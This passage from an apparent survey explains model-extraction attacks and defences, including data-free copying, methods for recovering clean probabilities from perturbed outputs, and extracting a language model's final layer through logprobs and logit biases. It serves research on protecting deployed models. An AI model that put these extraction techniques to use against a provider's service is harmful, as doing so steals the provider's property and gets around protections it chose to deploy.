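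This retraining would hurt honest users who rely on the model's confidence. If it fully succeeds, the model returns the same near-certain vector for a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one, and no threshold can separate them. The definition of "undistillable" also assumes that the attacker already has true labels. An attacker without them can train on the served model's top labels, which the method is meant to keep accurate, so an "undistillable" model may still be a cheap source of labels.

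### Copying without any pictures

A copier who has no images can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The copier sends these images to the served model and trains the copy to match the answers. The copier then adjusts the generator to produce images on which the two models still disagree, and repeats the cycle. This adjustment requires gradients, which describe how the served model's answer changes with the image, but the copier can't compute them through someone else's service. MAZE and DFME, two of these data-free attacks, estimate the gradients by changing an image slightly and comparing the answers, which takes many queries.

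Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER by allowing the DFME attack 2 million queries on MNIST, 20 million on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100. At 50 cents per thousand queries, these would cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the served model. DisGUIDE, a newer attack that trains two copies together, did better in tests by Yang and colleagues, reaching 94.0% compared with the served model's 95.5%.

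Nasty training offers some protection against DisGUIDE and DFME. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of the DisGUIDE copy to 68.9% and that of the DFME copy to 61.8%, while the served model lost 0.8 points. MAD did about equally well against DisGUIDE.

Other researchers have trained served models to resist copying through generated queries. MeCo trains the model to be robust to shifts in the distribution of queries. ACT fine-tunes it so that its output changes as much as possible on unfamiliar inputs. DNF uses a network that can answer from different depths, which makes its output less predictable to the copier.

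### Training against a simulated copier

MISLEADER replaces the original model t with a new model d, and trains d against a simulated copy f. The provider looks for the d that minimises

E[L(t(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(f(x̃), d(x̃))],

where L measures disagreement, x is a training picture and x̃ is a distorted one. The problem has two levels because f isn't fixed. For any d that the provider considers, f adapts to match it as closely as possible, and the provider wants a d that remains hard to match.

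Training alternates between the simulated copy and d. The provider first trains the copy for several steps to match d's answers on distorted pictures, which are made by cropping, flipping, warping, recolouring or removing colour. The provider then adjusts d so that its answers stay close to the original model's on ordinary pictures and far from the simulated copy's on distorted ones. The part of the loss for ordinary pictures also includes the true labels.

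The weight λ sets how much disagreement with the copy counts relative to agreement with the original. For example, if one candidate model disagrees with the original by 0.10 and with the copy by 0.20, and a second disagrees with the original by 0.15 and with the copy by 1.00, their objectives at λ = 0.01 are 0.098 and 0.140. The provider prefers the first model because its objective is lower. At λ = 0.1 the objectives are 0.08 and 0.05, so the provider prefers the second. The two tie at λ = 0.0625. Cheng and colleagues tuned λ between 0.001 and 0.1 but don't show how the results vary with it, so a provider can't tell from their results how much accuracy it would lose for a given amount of resistance to stealing.

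The loss also doesn't match the stated goal. A provider wants the copy to differ from the original model, but the second term rewards differences between the copy and d. A copy could fail to reproduce d's peculiar answers to warped pictures and still classify ordinary pictures well.

The final service averages the probabilities of three such models with different architectures (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121). The provider trains each one against a simulated copy with the same architecture. Cheng and colleagues found that copies learned best from a served model that shared their architecture, so a mixture leaves the copier without an architecture that matches exactly.

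The table compares defences against data-free attacks. Accuracies are in percent, the copy is a ResNet-18, and MAD and GRAD² had an L1 budget of 1.0.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 served | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels | CIFAR-100 served | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 72.6 |
| MAD | 94.6 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 75.4 | 38.7 | 71.8 |
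| GRAD² | 94.7 | 79.3 | 84.3 | 75.6 | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| MeCo | 94.2 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 29.6 | 59.3 |
| ACT | 94.3 | 46.6 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 24.0 | 55.4 |
| DNF | 94.3 | 53.9 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 18.0 | 53.0 |
| MISLEADER | 95.5 | 40.7 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 15.3 | 55.8 |

Retraining protected the model much better than MAD or GRAD². MISLEADER held copiers who used probabilities to the lowest accuracy, but a copier can use the label-only attack instead and reach 71.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack was stronger even against an undefended model, and it used 10 million queries instead of 200 million. It starts from a generator already trained on unrelated pictures, so the differences between the two columns don't come only from using labels instead of probabilities. ACT and DNF held the label-only attack to slightly lower accuracy than MISLEADER did.

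The served model's accuracy rose under MISLEADER. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from several distilled models, but averaging three networks usually improves accuracy anyway. To find how much the defense itself reduces accuracy, one would have to compare MISLEADER with an ordinary average of the same three networks.

MISLEADER is meant to work even if the copier's queries resemble honest ones, but it may be weakest in that case. The first term of the loss keeps d's answers close to the original's on the provider's kind of picture, so a copier who has such pictures should receive answers that teach nearly as well as the original's. Tests with generated images don't cover this case. In a separate test with Knockoff Nets, MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.4% to 54.9%, and Cheng and colleagues describe the queries as similar to the training data. However,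 their figures for EDM, a rival defence, match those in *D-ADD* to the decimal, and the copier in *D-ADD* used unrelated pictures, so the copier in this test may have used them too. Cheng and colleagues leave copiers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### Deceptive predictions

For Model-Guardian, Yang and colleagues trained a detector and left the served model unchanged. The detector passes each query through a separate pretrained network and computes the gradient of that network's output with respect to the pixels. The gradient hides most of the picture's content but keeps the traces that generators leave. Three classifiers, each trained on a different source of generated images, then examine the gradient, and the detector flags the query if any of them returns a positive result. On average, the detector caught 94.9% of generated queries and wrongly flagged 4.1% of real pictures.

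With K classes and an added constant r, the deceptive prediction for a flagged query is

ỹₖ = (yₖ + r)/(1 + Kr).

With ten classes and r = 0.5, a top probability of 0.99 drops to 0.25 and the other nine rise to about 0.08 each. The formula interpolates between the clean vector and a flat one, so the provider can calculate the largest possible total change in advance. It is 2r(K − 1)/(1 + Kr), which is 1.5 in this example and 0.6 at r = 0.05.

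Deceptive predictions, used on every query without the detector, lowered the DisGUIDE copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to 79.9% at r = 0.05 and to 61.2% at r = 0.5. Raising r to 2 did not lower it further because the probability vectors were already almost flat. The detector and the rule that cuts off suspicious customers reduced the copy's accuracy to 17.9% without deceptive predictions, and to 14.9% with them. Deceptive predictions matter most when a copier avoids the cut-off by spreading its queries over many accounts, a weakness that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

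A copier who knows r can undo the change, apart from rounding, by computing yₖ = (1 + Kr)ỹₖ − r. The copier can probably also estimate r from a confident answer, where the least likely class has a clean probability near zero and a returned probability near r/(1 + Kr). In the example, that returned probability is 0.083, which gives r = 0.5. Yang and colleagues didn't test a copier who does this.

### Retraining compared with editing

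Once deployed, a nasty teacher needs only one ordinary pass through the network per query, while MISLEADER needs three, one for each of its models. Editing the probabilities can be much faster or much slower. Yang and colleagues measured 0.017 milliseconds for the deceptive prediction but 77 milliseconds to compute the detector's gradient, and MAD's gradients can take even longer.

Retraining takes more work to set up. For a nasty teacher, the provider trains two full networks and serves one. For MISLEADER, the provider trains the original, the three replacements and their simulated copies. A provider can add deceptive predictions to an existing model with one line of code, although it must still train the detector.

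Only editing each answer can guarantee that its probabilities stay within a budget ε of the original model's. Nasty training rewards distance from the normal output, and MISLEADER controls average disagreement on the training images, so a particular honest user may receive probabilities far from the original ones. The provider could also run the original model and blend the two outputs until the result is within ε, but it would then be editing each answer and running an extra network.

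Retraining also fixes the strength of the defense in advance. To change ω or λ, the provider must train and deploy a new model or keep several versions ready, but it can change ε or r at any time without retraining and set them separately for each customer.

Retraining has an advantage for models that the provider ships as software, because it puts the protection in the parameters rather than in a separate step that a customer might remove. It may also help when a model is too confident for editing to work, because it can change how the model spreads its probability. *ADS-C* reports that overconfidence made its own edits ineffective at low strength and a poor trade-off at high strength. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) extends retraining to language models.

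## Recovering the clean probabilities, and defences built to resist recovery

A provider that alters its model's output probabilities still computes a clean probability vector for each query, and a copier can try to recover it. The copier applies a recovery function r to each altered vector ỹ and trains the copy on r(ỹ) instead of ỹ. A crude recovery function keeps only the top label, while more sophisticated ones estimate all the clean probabilities.

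### Learning to undo an alteration

Lee and colleagues tried to recover the clean probabilities from their own defence, reverse sigmoid, on CIFAR-10. They gave the copier 16,670 pairs of clean and altered vectors from the served model and fitted two recovery functions to them, a linear regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The regression recovered a fixed amount of the lost information. The network recovered more, but its recovery was smaller where the alteration was larger. Even so, a copy trained on the network's output reached an agreement of only 22%, against 40% for one trained on the altered vectors. The network had learned to minimise the average KL divergence from the clean vectors, which doesn't guarantee that the right class gets the highest probability.

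The test also gave the copier the provider's clean outputs, which no customer has. However, a copier who knows the defence does not need them. Reverse sigmoid applies one fixed formula to every answer, so the copier can apply the same formula to its own models' outputs and collect as many pairs of clean and altered vectors as it likes. It can then use ordinary supervised learning to train a model that predicts the clean vector from the altered one.

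If no two clean vectors lead to the same altered vector, exact recovery is possible in principle. Otherwise the copier has to estimate the clean vector from several candidates. Under one setting of reverse sigmoid, (0.849, 0.150, 0.001) and (0.849, 0.001, 0.150) for cat, fox and dog both become (0.652, 0.174, 0.174). The estimate with the smallest expected squared error, called the Bayes estimator, is the average of the candidates weighted by how common each one is. If the copier's own models put fox second three times out of four, the estimate is (0.849, 0.113, 0.038), which gives the exact probability for cat and rough estimates for fox and dog.

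Adding fresh random noise to each answer doesn't prevent this kind of learning, because a copier can repeat a query and average the answers to estimate the expected altered vector, which is still a fixed function of the clean one.

### D-DAE

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, added a step for copiers who don't know which defence they face. A detector first infers the defence from the answers, and the copier then trains a recovery network for that defence. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two steps. Its detector learns how the distribution of altered answers differs from that of unaltered ones. Copiers can produce examples of both by running their own models with and without each known defence.

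Tang and colleagues rebuilt the recovery step to test ModelGuard, but left out the detector because they assumed the copier already knows the defence. The copier trains 20 small "shadow" models on a labelled sample of its own pictures and runs all 50,000 query pictures through each of them. It sees the clean outputs because it owns these models, and it applies the provider's defence to each one. This gives 1,000,000 pairs of clean and altered vectors, which it uses to train a three-layer network to recover the clean vector from the altered one. It then runs the provider's real answers through that network and trains the copy on the results. The method depends on the shadow models' outputs resembling the served model's. If the shadow models are much less confident than the served model, the network learns to recover the wrong kind of vector.

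The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Knockoff Nets copies trained on the served answers, then of copies trained on the answers D-DAE recovered. Reverse sigmoid and MAD kept the top label, and their largest L1 distance was about 1.0.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 → 80.8 | 57.7 → 61.4 | 62.8 → 63.6 | 84.9 → 85.6 |
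| MAD | 66.2 → 80.2 | 49.9 → 60.9 | 59.4 → 63.1 | 83.6 → 84.8 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2 → 77.4 | 52.1 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 61.9 | 82.8 → 77.3 |

Recovery weakened MAD the most. On Caltech256, MAD had lowered the copy's accuracy by 16.8 points, and recovery restored 14.0 of them. On the bird classifier, recovery restored about half of the loss. Against Adaptive Misinformation, recovery mostly made the copy less accurate, probably because the defence's false answers give the recovery network very little information about the clean vector.

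*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* reports much larger gains, with improvements in the copy's accuracy of up to 82.42% across five datasets and four defences. A gain that large is possible only where the defence had left the copy with very low accuracy. The attack also showed promising results on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, though the researchers did not know what defences, if any, those services used.

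### The provider's problem when the copier can recover

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard for a copier who knows the defence in full, can reproduce it, knows the served model's architecture and can send unlimited queries. The provider wants the copy's loss to be as high as possible after recovery:

maximise L(r(ỹ), y), subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε, the same top label, and a valid probability vector.

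L measures how far the recovered vectors are from the clean ones, and the copier picks r to minimise it. The formula also covers copiers who never explicitly recover the vectors. Whatever training method they use, the finished copy gives a vector for each query, and they could have reached the same result by recovering those vectors first and then training on them normally.

The provider doesn't know r. Tang and colleagues developed two variants of ModelGuard, which deal with this problem in different ways.

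In ModelGuard-W (for "weak"), the provider assumes that the copier trains on roughly what it receives. The provider wants to maximise the cross-entropy −Σ yₖ ln ỹₖ, but that problem is hard to solve exactly. It therefore swaps the two vectors to get −Σ ỹₖ ln yₖ, which is linear in ỹ and can be maximised with a linear program. Each unit of probability placed on class k adds −ln yₖ to this objective, so the least likely class adds the most. For a clean vector of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the amounts per unit are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. A provider with a budget of 0.4 therefore moves 0.20 from cat to dog and returns (0.50, 0.20, 0.30).

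A copier who knows the rule can nearly reverse it. Only two clean vectors produce that answer at that budget, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.00, 0.30). If they are equally common, the best guess is their average, (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), which has the right confidence in cat and is off by 0.10 on each of the other two classes.

In ModelGuard-S (for "strong"), the provider supposes that the copier uses the best recovery function there is. The provider can't compute the loss under that function, but it can bound it. For every possible r,

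average squared error per entry ≥ (1/2πe) · exp(2h/n),

where n is the number of entries in all the clean vectors and h is their conditional entropy, in nats, given the altered vectors. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the clean vectors remain to someone who has seen the altered ones. Suppose all the copier can tell about a probability is that it lies in a range 0.2 wide, with every value equally likely. Then h is ln 0.2 and the bound is 0.0023. The copier's best guess, the middle of the range, has an expected squared error of 0.0033. Halving the range divides both numbers by four. If an alteration can be reversed exactly, h is minus infinity and the bound is zero.

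(Tang and colleagues count all K entries of each vector. Strictly, only K − 1 of them are free, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the formula needs the smaller count. With all K, the entropy is always minus infinity.)

The provider raises the bound by raising h, which is the same as lowering the mutual information between the clean and altered vectors (how much one reveals about the other). Suppose the clean vector is equally likely to be (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) or (0.62, 0.14, 0.24), so telling which it is takes one bit of information. If the provider returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) in both cases, the answer provides no information about which vector is the clean one. If it returns the clean vector three-quarters of the time and the other one otherwise, each answer provides about 0.19 bits, and a copier can learn more by repeating the query if each answer is a fresh random draw. Tang and colleagues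 therefore merge vectors instead of randomising them.

By the data processing inequality, no computation on an altered vector can extract more information about the clean one than the altered vector already holds, whether an honest user or a copier runs it. An honest user who knows the defence could also run D-DAE, so a reversible alteration misleads mainly the honest users who don't reverse it. An irreversible alteration removes the same information for everyone. The provider can still exploit the fact that the two parties need different information. A company that acts only on the top probability loses nothing if the provider returns the same output for vectors that differ only in how fox and dog share the remainder, but a copier wants that remainder as well. ModelGuard doesn't use this difference, since its budget counts a change to any class equally.

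### How ModelGuard-S merges answers

The provider keeps an ordered list of reference vectors for each top label. When it computes a new clean vector, it returns the first vector on the list that lies within the budget. If none does, it adds the new vector to the end of the list and returns it unaltered.

Suppose the budget is 0.4 and the list for "cat" is empty. The first query gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which becomes reference A. The second gives (0.62, 0.14, 0.24). Its distance from A is 0.28, so the customer receives A. The third gives (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), which is 0.60 from A, so it becomes reference B. The fourth gives (0.57, 0.15, 0.28), which is closer to B, at 0.24, than to A, at 0.36, but the customer receives A because A comes first on the list.

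The order matters because the list grows. If the provider always returned the nearest reference, a copier who sent the fourth picture both before and after B was added would have received A the first time and B the second. The copier could then infer that the clean vector lies between the two. Tang and colleagues tested this leak by sending 50,000 queries twice to a provider that always returned the nearest reference. Fewer than 5% of the answers changed, but on those the copier's average error fell by about a third on Caltech256, from 0.300 to 0.193, and by almost half on CIFAR10. Too few answers changed to make a noticeable difference to the copy.

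Keeping the list in order closes this leak only if all customers share one list. If each account has its own, a copier with two accounts can build two different lists, send the same picture from each account and compare the returned references.

### ModelGuard against earlier defences

Tang and colleagues tested eight settings, including no defence, on classifiers for Caltech256, CUB200, CIFAR100 and CIFAR10. The copier sent 50,000 photographs from ImageNet or a reduced version of it, and the copy had the same architecture as the served model. Where the researchers could control the L1 distance, they capped it at about 1.0.

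They tried plain copying, label-only copying, D-DAE, an attack that adds a self-supervised training task, and a smoothing attack that queries three cropped or mirrored versions of each picture and averages the answers. They also built two attacks, partial Bayes and D-DAE+. Partial Bayes uses a table of 1,000,000 clean vectors and their altered versions. For each answer, the copier finds the entries whose altered versions are close to that answer and averages their clean vectors. D-DAE+ trains D-DAE's recovery network on the same table.

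The next table shows the copy's accuracy in percent under plain copying and then under the most successful attack.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 → 83.0 | 71.3 → 71.3 | 66.0 → 66.0 | 87.3 → 87.9 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 → 82.8 | 57.7 → 71.4 | 62.8 → 65.4 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| MAD | 66.2 → 82.8 | 49.9 → 71.2 | 59.4 → 65.3 | 83.6 → 87.2 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2 → 82.8 | 52.1 → 71.6 | 63.5 → 65.6 | 82.8 → 87.1 |
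| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5 → 81.8 | 63.3 → 66.3 | 63.6 → 64.8 | 86.9 → 87.4 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0 → 80.8 | 32.1 → 67.7 | 53.1 → 62.5 | 75.1 → 85.6 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7 → 75.2 | 53.0 → 55.6 | 57.5 → 59.7 | 84.1 → 85.4 |
| Top label only | 72.5 → 75.8 | 49.1 → 53.3 | 55.5 → 61.2 | 83.5 → 86.2 |

The served models scored 85.7%, 82.2%, 75.1% and 93.7%. Only Adaptive Misinformation lowered those figures, by between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

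Of the defences, ModelGuard-W most harmed a copier who trained on the returned probabilities as given, but the partial Bayes attack undid most of that harm. Even without recovering the clean probabilities, a copier facing ModelGuard-W on Caltech256 could have reached 72.5% instead of 56.0% by training on the labels. Against ModelGuard-S, no attack gained more than four points over plain copying. Rounding also turns different probability vectors into the same output, but it leaves so many distinct outputs that the copier loses little.

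The partial Bayes attack is a harsher test than a provider is likely to face. To fill the table, Tang and colleagues drew 20 random vectors around each of the served model's clean vectors for the copier's queries, which a real copier doesn't have. The draws were also close to the originals. On Caltech256, a clean probability of 0.70 would typically vary by only 0.01 in the table. Tang and colleagues point out that the copier isn't told which clean vector belongs to which picture, but the altered answer may often be enough to identify it. This could explain why, against Adaptive Misinformation on Caltech256, the partial Bayes attack regained 6.6 points, while D-DAE, which a real copier could carry out, regained 1.2.

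The high figures for the older defences are therefore closer to an upper limit on recovery than to an estimate of its likely success. The harsh test also strengthens the evidence for ModelGuard-S, which held up even against a copier with this help. Tang and colleagues add that they couldn't run the full Bayes attack, which needs a table of every possible clean vector, and that their partial table may give biased guesses.

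Copies made with a variant of Jacobian augmentation were worse throughout, but recovering the clean probabilities improved them too. Under MAD on Caltech256, recovery raised the accuracy of such a copy from 8.5% to 36.3%.

At budgets between 0.25 and 2, ModelGuard-S kept the partial Bayes copy's accuracy lower than reverse sigmoid, MAD or ModelGuard-W did. The other three defences did little to resist the partial Bayes attack until the budget passed about 1.5. ModelGuard-S is also fast, because the provider only has to compare each vector with a list. At a budget of 1.5, the list hardly grew after the first 4,000 queries. Only MAD and ModelGuard-W slowed the service much.

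### What ModelGuard adds to a bare label

In three of the four columns, the best copy under ModelGuard-S is slightly less accurate than the best copy under label-only answers. This advantage can't be real, because ModelGuard-S never changes the top label, so a copier can discard the probabilities and run any attack that works on labels. The smoothing attack produced the best label-only copies, with accuracies of 75.8% on Caltech256 and 61.2% on CIFAR100, and it would have produced the same copies from ModelGuard-S's labels. Tang and colleagues did apply smoothing to ModelGuard-S, but they averaged the full probability vectors instead of the labels.

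Tang and colleagues explain in their instructions for rerunning the experiments that they did separate runs of the label-only attack only for reverse sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation. For defences that keep every label, they reused the result for label-only answers. The same reasoning applies to the smoothed version, and reusing the result there would remove the apparent lead.

ModelGuard-S can therefore protect a model at most as well as withholding the probabilities. On the bird classifier it protected slightly less. The best copy scored 55.6%, against 53.3% when the copier saw only labels. Hiding the probabilities helped most on that classifier, where a copy of the undefended model scored 71.3%, 18 points higher than the label-only copy. On CIFAR10 the difference was less than two points. For ten-class models like the CIFAR10 one, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current preventive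 defence stops a label-only attack on an image classifier. They tested two defences that change a small fraction of the labels.

ModelGuard-S benefits honest users, who get some probabilities back. Tang and colleagues measured this benefit on one task, recognising pictures unlike the training data by their low top probability. The score was the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher top probability than an unfamiliar one. Bare labels score 50%, the same as guessing, because every top probability is 1. With ModelGuard-S, the score stayed at 80% or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases above 70% for budgets up to 1.5.

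The defence is less useful to people who need an accurate probability for a particular input. Under a budget of 1.0, a top probability can move by up to 0.5, so the provider might return 0.50 for a letter that the model had classified with a probability of 0.95. The direction and size of the error depend on which reference vector entered the list first. Tang and colleagues don't report calibration error, which a customer with a fixed threshold would want to see before relying on these probabilities.

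### Successors and later tests

*QUEEN* gives up the promise to keep every label. The provider tracks how much of each class a customer's queries have covered, by mapping the served model's internal features for each picture onto a plane. Pictures near the middle of a class count most, because they teach a copy most. Once the covered share of a class passes a threshold, the provider tries to reverse the copy's training. With cross-entropy loss, an answer y moves the copy's logits in the direction y − f, where f is the copy's current output. To turn that direction round, the provider needs an answer ỹ for which ỹ − f equals f − y, which gives

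ỹ = 2f − y.

The provider estimates f by averaging a random selection of its own shadow models. If y is (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) and f is (0.20, 0.50, 0.30), the formula gives (−0.26, 0.76, 0.50). Because this has a negative entry, the provider returns the valid probability vector closest to it in direction, (0, 0.60, 0.40). This changes the top label from cat to fox, and an honest user with many ordinary cat pictures could cross the threshold just as a copier could.

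*QUEEN* cites ModelGuard's entropy bound as a guarantee against recovery, but the bound holds for any defence and equals zero for one that alters nothing. It protects the provider only if the altered answers leave much uncertainty about the clean ones. With QUEEN, a copier with a good estimate of f could compute 2f − ỹ and recover most of y. The random choice of shadow models makes this harder, but the theorem doesn't quantify the added difficulty.

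Researchers have also applied recovery to services that return no probabilities. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) attack encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other software to use. Their attack detects the defence, then uses a generative model to restore the clean output. They report that it raised the accuracy of copied encoders by up to 24.63%, including against several defences at once.

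D-DAE and the partial Bayes attack have become standard tests for other kinds of defence. *Neural Honeytrace*, revised in January 2026, applies them to watermarks. In its own watermark, the provider shifts an answer towards a chosen class in proportion to how closely the query resembles a set of secret trigger pictures, so a copy trained on such answers tends to put the triggers in that class. MEA-Defender, an older watermark, worked on 61.8% of triggers when a copy of a CIFAR-10 model was trained on the answers as served, but on only 15.6% after the smoothing attack. With Neural Honeytrace the figures were 65.0% and 68.8%.

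Neural Honeytrace explains why older watermarks fail using the same information theory as ModelGuard. If the copier keeps only the top label, that label takes up all the information the answer can carry, so a watermark can be added only by making some labels wrong. Neural Honeytrace therefore flips labels at random, more often for queries that resemble the triggers, and spreads the watermark over thousands of answers. In the CIFAR-10 test, label-only copying reduced the watermark's success to 47.8% but did not remove it.

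The partial Bayes attack raised the accuracy of that CIFAR-10 copy from 83.2%, when trained on the answers as served, to 85.8%, while D-DAE lowered it to 61.1%. Recovery with a badly matched network can produce a less accurate copy than no recovery at all, as in Lee and colleagues' first test. A provider that tries only one recovery attack may therefore overestimate its defence if that attack fails.

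For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests a simpler form of recovery that needs no knowledge of the defence. The copier rewrites the served text before training on it, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating it from English to French and back. Rewriting can weaken hidden marks that show where the text came from, but it can also remove details the copier wanted to learn. The benchmark therefore trains a fresh copy on the rewritten text and measures the copy's abilities, its resemblance to the original model, and the strength of the marks.

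## Altering token probabilities in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, randomly samples one token from those probabilities, and adds it to the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer produces 1,000 softmax vectors, or 100 million probabilities. Most users see only the sampled text.

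A provider can alter the token probabilities it reports or the distribution it samples from. Some services report logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities, to customers who request them. The provider can alter these values and still sample from the original distribution, which leaves the generated text unchanged. Alternatively, it can alter the sampling distribution, which changes the text all users receive.

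### What a copier learns from text alone

Altering only the reported logprobs does little to stop a copier who trains on the model's text. The copier sees one token at each position, as with a classifier that returns only a label, but a language model usually draws that token at random according to its probabilities instead of always returning the most likely one. If the clean probabilities of three candidate tokens are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a copier who collects many similar passages will find the tokens in about those proportions.

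In the notation of the first section, training on a text that contains token k moves the copy along row k of G. Over many samples, the rows appear in proportion to their clean probabilities, so the average update is Gᵀy, the same as if the provider had returned the full vector. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove this for whole sequences sampled at temperature 1 in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Hiding the logprobs therefore makes the copy's training noisier but doesn't misdirect it, so a provider who wants to misdirect a copier who trains on text has to change the text.

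Small changes add up over a long answer. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being a damaging one, independently of the others. The chance that a 1,000-token answer contains at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose the altered distribution lies at an L1 distance of ε from the clean one. Even if the provider matches the two draws as closely as possible, they give different tokens with probability ε/2. A 0.1% chance of changing a token corresponds to an L1 distance of only 0.002, whereas GRAD² began to do serious harm on image classifiers at around 0.5. Even a distance of 0.1 would change one token in twenty, and a 100-token answer would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one change.

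Many changes are harmless, since one word can often replace another. A model may also correct an error later in its output. But because it computes each new token from the text so far, a wrong number early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

### Recovering a final layer from logprobs

An attacker can also use logprobs to recover some of a model's parameters directly, without training a copy, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state h, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token to get the vector of logits, Wh. Because d is much smaller than the vocabulary, the model can produce only a small family of logit vectors, the combinations of W's d columns. If d were 1 and the single column were (2, 1, −1), every logit vector would be a multiple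 of that column, and an attacker would spot the pattern after two or three prompts.

For a real model, the attacker collects more than d logit vectors from different prompts and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to count how many are independent, which gives d. The same calculation yields W up to an unknown d × d matrix A, because WA and A⁻¹h produce the same logits as W and h.

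The attacker needs complete logit vectors for this, but the services returned logprobs for only a handful of top tokens. They also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. The attacker could add a large bias to a few tokens to bring them into the top handful, then read their logprobs and subtract the bias. Including the same token in every query put all the readings on the same scale.

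Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden dimensions, d, were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered d for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. The final layer can't answer questions by itself, so stealing it is a much smaller theft than stealing a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The defenses Carlini and colleagues proposed include refusing requests that combine logit biases with logprobs, and adding noise to the logits. Refusing those requests affects only the few customers who need both features at once, whereas noise makes the logprobs less precise for everyone who uses them.

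Providers have mostly withheld logprobs rather than altering them. In 2025, OpenAI's chat API returned logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, a form of the top-k truncation used for classifiers. It returned none for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's API offered none at all. Javaheri and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that closed models usually return the unaltered final answer with a summary of the reasoning behind it.

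A provider that falsified logprobs instead of withholding them would not affect the accuracy of the text, but it would harm customers who act on the numbers, as the letter-sorting company does with its threshold. Customers could also detect the false values easily. If the provider reports 0.50 for a token that the model draws 70% of the time, a customer who repeats the query 100 times will see the token about 70 times, give or take 5. A copier could correct important logprobs in the same way by sending the extra queries.

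### How antidistillation sampling chooses tokens

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) alters the distribution that the provider samples from. It targets the long reasoning that many models write out before an answer, which is valuable for training a copy. Each sampled token is meant to remain plausible under the unaltered distribution and also to make a copy trained on it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.

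The provider first needs a surrogate model, which Savani and colleagues call a proxy student. It also needs a downstream loss ℓ, which measures how badly the surrogate performs on the chosen task. If a copier trains the surrogate on token k, its parameters w move a small step along ∇ log fₖ(w), the direction that makes token k more likely. For a small enough step, the resulting change in the downstream loss is proportional to

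Δₖ = ⟨∇ℓ(w), ∇ log fₖ(w)⟩.

A positive Δₖ means that learning token k makes the surrogate worse at the task.

This is the value c = Gz from gradient redirection, with the target direction z set to ∇ℓ instead of a vector of ones. The provider therefore pushes the copy towards performing poorly on a particular task.

Computing Δₖ separately for every token would take as many gradients as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by computing g = ∇ℓ(w) once and storing a second surrogate with the slightly worse parameters w + δg, where δ is a small number (10⁻⁴ in their experiments). At each step of the text, the provider runs both surrogates and compares their logprobs:

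Δₖ ≈ [log fₖ(w + δg) − log fₖ(w)] / δ.

If the worsened surrogate assigns a token a higher probability than the original surrogate does, training the original on that token would make it worse. For example, if the original gives a token a logprob of −2.3000 and the worsened one gives it −2.2998, Δ is 2. Two forward passes give Δ for the entire vocabulary. With the 3-billion-parameter surrogate and 7-billion-parameter served model used in the experiments, the two passes would nearly double the computation per token.

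The provider then adds λΔₖ to each token's scaled logprob and samples from

qₖ ∝ exp(log pₖ/τ + λΔₖ),

where p is the served model's clean distribution, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. (Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it makes damaging tokens more likely. The penalty falls on the copy.)

Suppose the clean probabilities of three tokens are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, τ is 1, and the added terms λΔ are −0.5, 0 and 1. Multiplying each probability by e raised to its added term gives 0.425, 0.200 and 0.272, and rescaling gives (0.47, 0.22, 0.30). The L1 distance from the clean probabilities is 0.45, so this alteration would change the sampled token about 23% of the time.

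Antidistillation sampling has no L1 budget. At τ = 1, the altered distribution is the one that maximises

λ Σₖ qₖΔₖ − KL(q ‖ p),

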